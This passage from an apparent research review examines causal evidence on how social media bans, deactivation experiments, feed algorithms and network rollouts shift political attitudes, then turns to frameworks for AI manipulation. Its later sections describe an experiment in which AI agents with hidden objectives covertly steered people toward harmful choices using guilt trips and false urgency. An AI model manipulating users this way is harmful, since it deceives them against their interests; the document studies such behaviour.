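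The ban seems to have had a more lasting effect on whose posts drew likes than on which news sites people shared. According to a summary of *The partisan effects of social media bans*, right-leaning users received about 73% of likes before the ban, 90% during it and 80% afterwards, so about two-fifths of the increase remained. The typical slant of the news people shared went from 0.27 to 1.26 on the ideology scale, then back to 0.30.

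A platform can become more conservative even if none of its users do. If 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning users post equally often, and nine of the left-leaning users leave for good, the right-leaning share of posts rises from 50% to 55%. Ventura and colleagues couldn't have detected changes in users' views in these comparisons, because they fixed each user's ideology score using links from before the ban. Their study shows that the ban changed what people would see on X. Finding out whether it changed what Brazilians wanted would require surveys of people who left, people who stayed and people who had never used X.

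Partisan differences in evasion would also complicate such a survey. Suppose the ban stops 90 of every 100 left-leaning users and 40 of every 100 right-leaning ones. If the two groups are equal in size before the ban, more than two-thirds of the people who lose access are on the left. Any complier effect would mainly describe them and would reveal little about X's effect on Bolsonaro's supporters.

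Other bans have divided users differently. Golovchenko found no partisan difference in compliance with Ukraine's 2017 block of the Russian network VKontakte, according to *Echo Chambers After the Ban* (Ventura, Barrie and colleagues, 2025). Nigerians soon got around their government's June 2021 ban of Twitter, according to *How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (2024). Few people outside the president's camp supported that ban, and most Nigerians who signed up for Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter, didn't stay long. Because most users kept using Twitter, the ban would be of little use for estimating the effects of losing it.

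### When the ban is itself political news

A national ban can change attitudes even if the platform never did. Suppose Ana's government blocks her favourite network. No longer seeing its posts attacking the government raises her approval of the government by 3 points, but her anger at losing the network lowers it by 4. A survey would show a fall of 1 point, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had been making her like the government more. This is less of a problem with accidental outages, because users mostly blame the company.

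The conflict that leads to a ban can change behaviour before the ban begins. In Brazil, right-leaning and left-leaning users began to diverge in mid-August, as the dispute between X and the court escalated, so some of the divergence in September might have happened without a ban. Later events also affected how much people posted. FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens* reported 616,000 political posts a day in the month before the ban and 482,000 in the month after it. The volume then returned to its earlier level when an attack on the Supreme Court and a major police operation gave people more to argue about. A study that stopped in early November, rather than continuing into December, would have missed this recovery and found a lasting loss of political debate.

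Even a short outage can coincide with political events that might also change attitudes. TikTok stopped working in the United States on the evening of 18 January 2025, just before a law against it took effect. The company shut the app down voluntarily, as Tech Policy Press' *US Power Play Over TikTok Did Nothing to Protect Americans* points out. Any change in young Americans' attitudes that weekend could have come from losing the videos, from anger at Congress or from the coming change of president.

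Comparing heavy users of a banned platform with people who rarely used it would remove the effect of news that reached both groups equally. But heavy users would be angrier about the ban, which could affect their answers. Asking both groups about taxes or immigration, rather than about the judges who imposed the ban, would reduce this problem, though partisans may rally to their own side and change those answers too.

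## Randomized removals and feed changes as a check

People who lose a social network to a national ban, as Brazilians did in 2024, may also be angry at the judges who imposed it. Researchers can avoid this problem by offering randomly chosen users money to log off. Random assignment also removes the need for the parallel-trends assumption. However, these experiments change access for individuals rather than whole societies, and rarely for more than a few months.

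### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

The largest of these experiments took place before the 2020 American presidential election. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Both groups were away for the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five. Meta, which owns both platforms, funded the study and took part in it but could not block the results.

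Some people in the six-week group logged back in, though their daily use was still about 83% lower than the control group's. Allcott and colleagues therefore used the random offer as an instrumental variable to estimate the complier effect of staying off entirely. The table gives most effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people differ. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.54 SD higher than other participants on knowledge of recent news. The vote measure counts a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0.

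| Effect of deactivation (95% range) | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge, SD | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | 0.011 (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| Affective polarization, SD | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Issue polarization, SD | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Vote for Trump, −1 to 1 | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | 0.011 (−0.012 to 0.034) |

None of these effects was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. But political participation fell significantly, mostly because people off the platforms posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the best estimate of Facebook's effect equals a year and a half of that growth, though an effect equal to three years of growth is also consistent with the data.

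The small effect on knowledge combines two opposite changes. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news, by 0.098 SD. But they may have become slightly better at telling false stories from true ones, and they were less likely to believe, for example, that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast.

The estimated effect on Trump's vote is equivalent to 1.3 of every 100 participants switching from Trump to Biden, which could decide a close election. But participants' opinion of Trump barely changed. Based on how closely opinion and vote usually go together, Allcott and colleagues would have expected the vote to change by only about 0.008, less than a third of the estimate.

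The result on issue polarization doesn't rule out a change in people's policy views, because the index measures the distance between Democrats and Republicans. If Facebook had moved both parties' supporters equally far to the right, leaving it might move both back to the left, and the distance would stay the same. The data contain a hint of this, since strong Democrats moved further from the other side when they left Facebook and strong Republicans moved closer to it, though the Republican change was not significant.

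Removal experiments elsewhere also found little effect on polarization. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) studied more than 2,200 people, half of whom left Facebook for a month during the 2022 French presidential election. Euronews (2024) reported that those who left knew less about politics and felt slightly better, but were no less polarized. In *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything*, Zengin also describes "minimal effects" in a Facebook experiment with 4,971 people during the 2024 American election.

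Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users in Brazil, described in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*. They asked a random group to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for the three weeks before the 2022 election. This group recalled 0.38 SD fewer false rumours, but on average it was no better at judging whether the rumours were true, and its polarization didn't change. People who used to receive political content several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while people who had rarely received any became worse, according to *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content…*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the study.

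### Turning X's algorithm on and off

A removal experiment can detect only the effects that reverse when people stop. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. About three-quarters of the 4,965 American participants were already using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, so about half had to switch.

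Turning the algorithm on moved people to the right by 0.12 SD on an index of all their policy and news attitudes (95% range 0.04 to 0.21). They gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Turning the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02 SD, which was not significant. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization.

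A significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another don't prove that the two effects differ. If turning the algorithm off undid the effect of turning it on, turning it off would have an effect of −0.12 SD, and the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.05 for that sum, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

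Gauthier and colleagues trace it to the accounts that people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones and 58% fewer posts from news organizations. Some participants then followed accounts it had shown them. Of those who turned the algorithm on, 11.7% followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. The researchers also recorded what the chronological feed would have shown each group. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been using the algorithm, so they would have kept seeing some of its selection after turning it off. People who turned it off during the experiment didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

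This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that opinions persist is an inference. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But people who like to control what they see may still react differently to new content, and reweighting by age or education can't correct for that.

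### More and less hostility in the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed what people saw in X's algorithmic feed without turning the algorithm off. They gave 1,256 users a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or support for undemocratic practices. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. Participants then rated the opposing party's supporters on a feeling thermometer from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer of the posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group's (95% range 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

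The two estimated effects are similar in size, unlike those of turning X's algorithm on and off, but the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised it by only 23% in the other. In proportion to the change in exposure, adding posts had more than four times the effect of removing them. That ratio is very uncertain, because both estimates have wide ranges and the added posts all came from the participant's own political side. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey after the experiment, so part of the reaction was probably passing irritation.

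### Paying people to watch or follow something new

Researchers can also pay people to use a medium they would normally avoid, instead of taking one away. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, did this in September 2020 with regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. The sample had about 800 people, 92% of them Republicans, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2022). More than 300 of them could earn $15 an hour for watching CNN, a rival network, if they passed quizzes on the programmes. They watched nearly six hours of it a week for four weeks.

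The CNN group became less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes. They also rated Trump about 3 degrees lower but were no less likely to vote for him, Broockman and Kalla say in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to what each channel leaves out. CNN covered Trump's handling of the pandemic far more than Fox did, while Fox gave more time to his diplomacy in the Middle East. Two months later, most participants had stopped watching CNN and the changes in their opinions had faded.

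*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer test with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. From August to December 2024, the researchers encouraged participants to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and paid some of them for passing quizzes on the videos. By the election, the quiz-takers' policy views were about 0.1 SD more liberal than those of people paid to follow non-political creators. Part of that gap came from the comparison group moving to the right. The researchers suspect that this group spent more time on social media when conservative content was doing well there. Creators who rarely mentioned politics changed policy views about as much as those who covered it constantly, and their followers trusted them more.

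A Ugandan experiment is the closest randomized counterpart to an internet rollout. Uganda's government had taxed daily use of social media since 2018, and researchers gave people three months of subsidized access. In a sample of 1,389 people, the subsidy reduced support for the ruling party among its previous supporters but had no effect on anyone else, according to *The Impact of Social Media Access on Political Support in Uganda* by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. J-PAL attributes the fall to criticism of the government that the supporters hadn't seen before. This fits the finding that 3G lowered approval most where the government controlled the press but not the internet.

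### Why rollouts often show larger effects than removals

Full 3G coverage lowered confidence in the national government by 6.3 percentage points, or about 0.13 SD. Leaving Facebook for five weeks changed Americans' faith in their elections by less than 0.04 SD in either direction. Part of this gap comes from the countries studied rather than the method, since the 3G study covered 116 countries and approval rose in the least corrupt ones. Natural and randomized experiments also give much closer results on partisan hostility in the United States, where broadband had a modest effect. They disagree most clearly on trust in government and votes.

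Rollout studies follow regions for years, while removals last weeks, so duration might explain why their results differ. If effects grew steadily, longer experiments should find larger ones. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms, including one that promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, on the feeds of 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. On average, affective polarization fell by 1.5 degrees, no more than Piccardi and colleagues achieved in a week. However, the extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The 3G study also suggests that effects don't need years to build, since government approval fell right after coverage jumped.

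So the gap doesn't seem to come mainly from a build-up over months, but these experiments can't rule out a build-up over years. Ana, whose settled opinions fade by half in five years, recovers 2.1 points after five weeks without the network and 2.7 points after six months. None of these experiments could reliably detect a difference that small.

The X study is more direct evidence that past use leaves lasting traces, because it found the asymmetry on a single platform in the same weeks. The traces may be in people's accounts more than in their minds. Fox viewers' opinions drifted back once they stopped watching CNN, whereas X users kept receiving posts from the accounts they had followed. If the traces are mostly in the accounts, deactivation should have larger effects than turning off the algorithm, because it cuts people off from those followed accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite,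 as support, the fall in Trump's vote in the 2020 experiment and an earlier experiment in which leaving Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced polarization. This support is thin, because the first effect was not significant after correction and the 2018 experiment's reduction in issue polarization (0.10 SD) did not recur in the much larger 2020 study.

Even a result of exactly zero in 2020 wouldn't have ruled out lasting effects, because voters had formed their opinions of Trump over many years, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out.

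Spillovers could also make the effects of rollouts look larger than those found in experiments. Suppose a network lowers approval of the government by 2 points through what users read themselves and by another 3 through what they tell their neighbours. A comparison of connected and unconnected towns measures all 5 points. An experiment that disconnects one person in a thousand measures at most 2, because that person still talks to everyone else. A proper test would randomize whole circles of friends and family, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no social media experiment that has done so. Spillovers can't be the whole explanation, however, because turning on X's algorithm moved people's views by 0.12 SD while their friends' feeds stayed the same.

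Parties and media also change what they produce once enough people are online. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study by Frimer and colleagues in which incivility among American politicians on Twitter rose by 23%, partly because uncivil tweets earned approval. Experiments that remove a few thousand people from Facebook miss such changes, because campaigns don't rewrite their messages when so few people leave. Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators would adapt.

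But rollout studies also miss much of this change. If a party becomes angrier everywhere, voters in unconnected towns hear it on television, and difference-in-differences subtracts the effect that connected and unconnected towns share. The estimate includes only changes that reach connected places more strongly, such as the online organizing of Italy's Five Star Movement. Changes in supply therefore explain local effects like that one better than they explain the gap in general.

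Removal experiments and rollouts also change media use for very different people. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 experiment, and fewer than 1 in 500 ended up in the main sample. Anyone who wouldn't give up Facebook for $150 stayed out. That probably excluded some of the people Facebook affects most, since deactivation had larger effects on participation and on faith in elections among heavier users. In a rollout, many of the people whose use changes are coming online for the first time, and 3G lowered approval twice as much among people without internet at home.

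These people also differ in what other news sources they have. Allcott and colleagues' control group reported getting political information 26 times a week, and leaving Facebook or Instagram reduced that by only about one. 3G changed far more for someone who had only state television. The Ugandan result supports this explanation, since the subsidy affected only people who had backed the government. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* describes a planned experiment in 23 countries that could test it more widely by asking more than 8,000 people to cut their social media use for two weeks.

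Publication bias may also widen the gap. Suppose the true effect of a rollout is 2 points and each study has a standard error of 2. An estimate is then significant only if it exceeds about 3.9 points, and the significant estimates average about 5. If journals published only those, the average published effect would be two and a half times the true one. Rollout researchers usually choose their instruments and outcomes after the rollout, which gives them more chances to find a significant result, although they have also published null results, such as the finding that German broadband favoured no party.

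For most of the large experiments, researchers registered their analyses in advance, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. For example, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues registered four groups for a 28-day experiment on X but report on three in *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*. Publication bias is still a poor explanation for the asymmetry on X, because Gauthier and colleagues preregistered the experiment that showed it and published the results for both directions together.

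## Telling information, changed preferences and manipulation apart

Turning on X's algorithm moved users' policy views to the right, and random assignment leaves little doubt that the algorithm was the cause. But the experiment doesn't show whether users learned something or came to want something different. Most studies of rollouts, lockdowns and outages don't show this either.

### Four explanations for one shift

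Suppose a social network reaches Ana's town. A month later, she tells a pollster she disapproves of the government, and she joins a march against it. At least four different changes could explain this.

She may have learned new facts, for example that a minister took bribes. She may have disapproved of the government for years but kept quiet, and the network may have made coordination easier by letting her see where her neighbours are meeting and how many plan to come. It may have changed salience, meaning which considerations come to mind when she judges the government. Or it may have changed her preferences, so that she ranks outcomes differently while believing the same things about them.

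A change in salience is easy to mistake for a change in preference. Suppose Ana gives the government 8 out of 10 for its roads and 2 for its honesty. When she thinks about politics, roads take up 80% of her attention and honesty takes up the rest, so her overall rating is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. After a month of posts about bribery, roads take up 30% of her attention, and her rating falls to 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8, although she has learned nothing new. An interviewer could ask her to think about both roads and honesty before answering. If her rating returns to 6.8, only salience changed. If it stays at 3.8, she has probably come to care more about honesty.

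A survey can also distinguish the Ana who saw the film about the minister's villas from the Ana who acquired a taste for upheaval. The interviewer asks each to imagine that both parties are certain to be honest. The Ana who saw the film still values a change of government at −2, so keeping the government is worth 10 to her, replacing it is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and she keeps it. The Ana with the new taste values change at 5, so replacing the government is worth 10 + 5 = 15 to her and she chooses the opposition. Since both are assuming the same facts, their answers differ only because their preferences do. This works only if people accept the premise, and a voter who is sure that all politicians steal may answer as if they do.

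| Explanation | What changed for Ana | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | Her beliefs | The effect follows real events and is small among people who already knew about them |
| Easier coordination | What she can do together with others | Behaviour changes more than private opinion, and more so when her neighbours use the same network |
| Salience | What comes to mind | The shift fades when the survey or the news brings up other issues |
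| Preferences | How she ranks outcomes | People who agree on the facts and consider the same issues still choose differently |

Several of these changes can happen to one person at once. Few studies of media have asked questions that hold the facts constant, so researchers mostly rely on indirect tests.

### Corruption scandals and 3G

The fall in approval after 3G arrived seems to be largely a result of people learning about corruption. To test this, Guriev and colleagues measured actual corruption incidents by how much space the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, gave to corruption in its reports on each country. When this measure was one standard deviation higher, the share of people who thought that corruption was not widespread in their government was 2.9 percentage points lower in regions with full 3G coverage. In regions without 3G, the difference was 0.4 points and not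 statistically significant. When there were no incidents, 3G had little effect on this belief. Results from a second measure, based on the Panama Papers leak of documents about offshore companies, also suggested that 3G helped expose real corruption.

3G strengthened the link between actual scandals and beliefs about corruption most in countries with relatively little corruption, where each scandal is bigger news. This also fits the idea that people were learning new information. A change in preferences could explain some of the results for approval, because people who came to care more about honesty would turn against corrupt governments and warm to clean ones. But that change wouldn't by itself explain why their beliefs about corruption followed actual scandals more closely.

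New facts still can't explain everything. If people's earlier beliefs were right on average, good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out, but approval fell overall. Guriev and colleagues suggest that official media may have made things look better than they were, or that social media favours bad news and readers don't allow for this, which would leave them with beliefs that are too negative. The study also had no data to test how far false stories contributed. In Europe, voters who had only learned that their government was corrupt could have chosen any opposition party, yet only populists gained. Guriev and colleagues accept that information can't fully explain this.

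### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

A social network can increase protest without turning the public against the government. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied VK, Russia's most popular social network, and the protests that followed fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary election. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, first opened it to fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University, who brought in friends and relatives from their home towns. The instrument for VK use is the number of students from each of 625 cities who belonged to Durov's five-year cohort at the university, controlling for the numbers in older and younger cohorts. A 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

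VK increased the pro-government vote in four elections between 2008 and 2016. If it had worked by spreading damaging facts, support for the government should have fallen. In a survey shortly before the 2011 election, people in cities with more VK users were more likely to give the government the best rating, no more likely to give it the worst, and somewhat less likely to say they might join a protest. Most posts about the country's leaders were neutral, and many were jokes.

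Other results are consistent with VK making protests easier to coordinate. VK's effect on protests was larger in bigger cities, where people gain more from learning when and where to meet, but its effect on votes was not. Protests were also smaller where users were split more evenly between VK and Facebook. In cities of more than 100,000 people, a one-standard-deviation increase in the evenness of the split was associated with 37% fewer protesters. Users of both networks were discussing the fraud, but friends on different networks can't easily plan together. The comparison by network split doesn't use the instrument, so the divided cities may have differed in other ways.

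These tests don't rule out one information explanation. VK may have made people like the government until the election and then, within days, shown them evidence of fraud. Enikolopov and colleagues reply that the protesters' demands went beyond fraud, and that VK still helped the ruling party in 2016. However, only about 0.4% of residents marched in the cities that had protests. VK could have changed the opinions of nearly all the protesters without visibly affecting a survey or an election result. The study is therefore stronger evidence that VK didn't turn the public against the government than that it left the protesters' views unchanged.

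The main estimate is also less secure than it seemed in 2020. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities. Once they corrected each city's distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which they use as controls, Durov's cohort no longer predicted VK use, and the F-statistic fell from 11.0 to 0.7. They attribute this to the correlation of 0.98 between the two distances and prefer to use driving distances, which raises the F-statistic to 14.4 and gives an effect of about 4.3 percentage points on the chance of a protest.

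That diagnosis is open to doubt. A high correlation between two controls doesn't by itself shrink the estimate for a third variable, and in the corrected regression both distances strongly predict VK use. Cities closer to Saint Petersburg than to Moscow may have taken up VK faster and sent more students there. However, controlling for only one distance gives results close to the originals. Coordination remains the most plausible explanation for the protests, but the instrument used to support it is fragile.

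### Late adopters of Twitter

The growth of Twitter in 2020 increased Black Lives Matter protests but had little clear effect on right-wing ones. If Twitter had only made it easier to coordinate, both might have grown, though right-wing newcomers would have found fewer allies on a platform that leaned left. Casanueva Artís and colleagues therefore turned to a survey from November 2020. Social media use made people want closer scrutiny of the police, according to an index of seven questions about topics such as body cameras and a ban on choke holds. The estimated effect on a second index, which measured awareness of racial inequality, was in the same direction but too noisy to be reliable.

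Casanueva Artís and colleagues interpret this as persuasion on particular issues, and so as a change in preferences. The unchanged views on abortion and the environment are good evidence against a general move to the left. But new information would also affect only the issues it concerns. Suppose a voter would support a ban on choke holds if it prevented more than 10 deaths a year. She watches the video of George Floyd's murder, reads about similar cases, and raises her estimate from 2 deaths to 20. She now supports the ban, but her threshold is still 10. She has learned nothing about abortion, so her view of it stays the same.

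Some of the survey's questions about racism are also partly about facts, such as whether racial problems are isolated cases. In a separate survey from June 2020, people in counties with more COVID-19 followed more news about Floyd, including on social media. That comparison doesn't use the instrument, but it is consistent with both new information and greater salience. Casanueva Artís and colleagues also suggest that newcomers learned from the many likes and shares what other people thought, which is another kind of information.

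The late adopters' preferences may still have changed, but the survey can't show it. A better test would give everyone the same figures on crime and police killings and then ask how much extra crime they would accept to prevent one killing.

### Brazilian soap operas and family size

Soap operas come closer to a case of preference change, because viewers know the characters are invented. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) studied the staggered arrival of Globo, the main producer of Brazil's soap operas, in which families were much smaller than real ones. Using census data from 1970 to 1991, they found that women in areas with Globo's signal had significantly lower fertility. The effect was strongest among women of lower socioeconomic status and those in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather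 than starting later.

Television could reduce fertility in other ways, such as by filling people's evenings or advertising goods that they might spend money on instead of children. But the content of the novelas and the names parents gave their children suggest that the stories themselves mattered. Names are useful evidence because they have few practical consequences that parents could learn about from television. Parents who name a daughter after a character probably like the character, or the life she leads.

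Globo may also have expanded first into areas where families were already shrinking. La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that this explains the result.

But even fiction can change beliefs. A woman who has never met a prosperous couple with two children may learn from a novela that such a life is possible, or conclude that her neighbours would no longer disapprove of it. She may have wanted a small family all along. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask women how many children they would want if money, contraception and their neighbours' opinions were the same for everyone. A change in preferences is more plausible here than in the 3G study, because the novelas told viewers little about the real world. But the birth figures alone can't establish it.

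### What would make a change manipulative

If novelas did change how many children women wanted, that alone wouldn't make them manipulative. Franklin and colleagues judge a change in preferences partly by what the person thinks of it. People have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. For example, someone may have racist instincts and wish that they didn't. People also have preferences about how their preferences form, so a change can be objectionable because of its result or its method. A viewer could be glad that she wants only two children and still object if she discovered that a broadcaster had planned the change.

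But the same influence can change a person's meta-preferences too. An app that hooks Ana on gambling might also make her proud to be a gambler, so she would approve of the change if researchers asked her only afterwards. They could ask her beforehand instead, but this would count against many good changes, since people often come to love things they once couldn't imagine enjoying. They could also ask what she would want with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing these conditions already depends on meta-preferences, because some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. Asking both before and after would at least identify the easier cases, in which the two answers agree.

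The four criteria in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mostly concern the system doing the influencing. One is whether the system has an incentive to change someone, which it does if the change would increase its reward during training. Designers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram. If one arrow runs from a recommendation to a user's preferences, and another from those preferences to the clicks that earn the system its reward, the system has an incentive to change what the user wants. A system rewarded over many steps has more opportunity to do this than one rewarded for a single click.

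But a system may fail to act on an incentive to manipulate, and it can manipulate without one, for instance by imitating manipulative writing in its training data. Incentives still matter, because designers can sometimes remove them before anyone is harmed, and because, according to the paper, they will probably cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn.

In this framework, a system intends an effect if researchers can best understand its behaviour as planning to produce that effect in order to serve its objective. This criterion would distinguish a systematic strategy from an accident, and it doesn't require the system to be conscious. The criterion is hard to apply because researchers can't simply read a language model's objective or its picture of the world from its internal workings, but they can change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. If flattery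 stops working on Ana and an assistant tries to make her feel guilty instead, that is better evidence of intent than one flattering answer.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Defining manipulation as covert influence would include too much, since hardly anyone understands how a recommendation algorithm works. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether an assistant tried to influence them may prompt them to say yes. Testing how well they can predict the system's behaviour avoids that problem, and gives a degree of covertness instead of a yes or no. But someone can understand a system well and still miss a particular attempt at influence.

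The last criterion, harm, is the reason most people care about manipulation. The paper cites Richens and colleagues, who define an action as harming someone if and only if she would have been better off overall without it. Some apparent manipulation seems to do good, however. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out. One reply is that bypassing people's judgement harms their autonomy even when the outcome is good. But if that counts as harm, all manipulation in this report's sense is harmful by definition, and the criterion no longer helps to tell it apart from other influence.

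### Why there is no neutral baseline

To say that an assistant harmed Ana, researchers need to compare her with how she would have been without it. The simplest baseline is Ana before she used it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* finds significant problems with this choice, because people change without being manipulated and many changes are good, such as learning from the news. Some researchers instead estimate "natural shifts", the changes that would have happened without the system, and natural experiments are well suited to this.

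But people who lack one medium aren't a neutral baseline either, because whatever they use instead also influences them. German households without broadband watched more television, and many Spaniards who lost Facebook for six hours switched to other apps. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, because it makes some actions easier and others harder. They also argue that even asking people about their preferences helps to form them, so a survey meant to measure the baseline would also influence it.

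When preferences change, it is also unclear which ones to judge the outcome by. Suppose Ana's new taste for upheaval leads her to cast the deciding vote for the opposition. By her old preferences, keeping the government is worth 8 and replacing it is worth 4, so she has lost 4. By her new preferences, keeping it is still worth 8 but replacing it is worth 11, so she has gained 3. Whether she meets the definition of harm therefore depends on which preferences we use, and she has no third set that could settle the matter.

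This doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. Researchers can still measure the size of a change against life without the assistant, as long as they don't treat that life as a standard of what Ana should want. They can also judge how the assistant influences Ana without deciding which version of her is right. Exploiting her loneliness to give her a taste for upheaval would be objectionable even if she later enjoyed it. Kanwal and Tran propose judging how preferences develop over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether the changes rest on sound evidence. These standards are value judgements too, but people who disagree about politics could accept them.

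### An experiment with hidden objectives

Researchers can learn little about the means of influence from data on access, so they have to vary those means directly. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three AI agents about imaginary decisions. The neutral agent aimed to benefit the user. The second had a hidden objective of steering the user toward a harmful option. The third had a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

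Each participant faced three scenarios, about either purchases or emotional problems such as conflicts with other people. Every scenario had one option the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful. In the purchase scenarios, the harmful options included a product that didn't exist. In the emotional scenarios, they were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

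| Share of cases | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden objective. Both sets of figures show that the hidden objective had a large effect. A control group matters because more than a quarter of purchase decisions became worse even with the neutral agent, which was meant to help.

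Adding the tactics did not significantly change these shares. The tactics may still be harmful, because the agent with only a hidden objective could have used similar ones without being told to. To isolate a tactic's effect, researchers would have to forbid it in one group and require it in another while keeping the objective the same.

The influence was fairly covert. Among participants whose agent had only a hidden objective, about 87% found the agent helpful. In the purchasing decisions, 13% of this group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 29% of those whose agent also had the tactics. Others may have been suspicious without saying so.

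Sabour and colleagues avoided the baseline problem by deciding in advance which options were harmful. That is reasonable when the option is a fictional product, but less so when it is venting to a friend, which some people might still choose after careful thought. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

Even in the clearest cases, the agents may have changed people's beliefs rather than their preferences. Someone who asks for a cheap, reliable laptop but chooses a bad one probably still wants a cheap, reliable one and has a false belief about which to buy. This is deception, like the campaigner's forged documents. After the conversation, researchers could tell participants the truth about every product and ask them to rate the options again. If the harmful product's rating fell back to its earlier level, the agent had mainly deceived them.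 If the rating stayed high among people who accepted the correction, the agent had probably changed what they wanted.

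## A common scale for media effects, and what carries over to assistants

Studies of media report their effects in units that are hard to compare, from points of approval to attacks per asylum seeker. Economists often convert them to a persuasion rate, which is the share of people not already convinced who change their behaviour because they received a message. The rate includes everyone who changed, whether the message informed them or altered what they want, so it measures the size of an effect but not its kind. The usual formula is:

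f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treated and control groups who take some action, such as voting for a party. Likewise, eT and eC are the shares who received the message, and y0 is the share who would take the action if nobody received it. Researchers rarely observe y0, so they usually substitute yC.

The first fraction is the complier effect, and the second adjusts for people who needed no persuading. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailer that raises turnout by only 1 percentage point. If it reached 10% of the treated group, and 80% would have voted anyway, then f = 0.01 / 0.10 × 1 / 0.20 = 50%. The mailer persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

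### Fox News and the 2000 election

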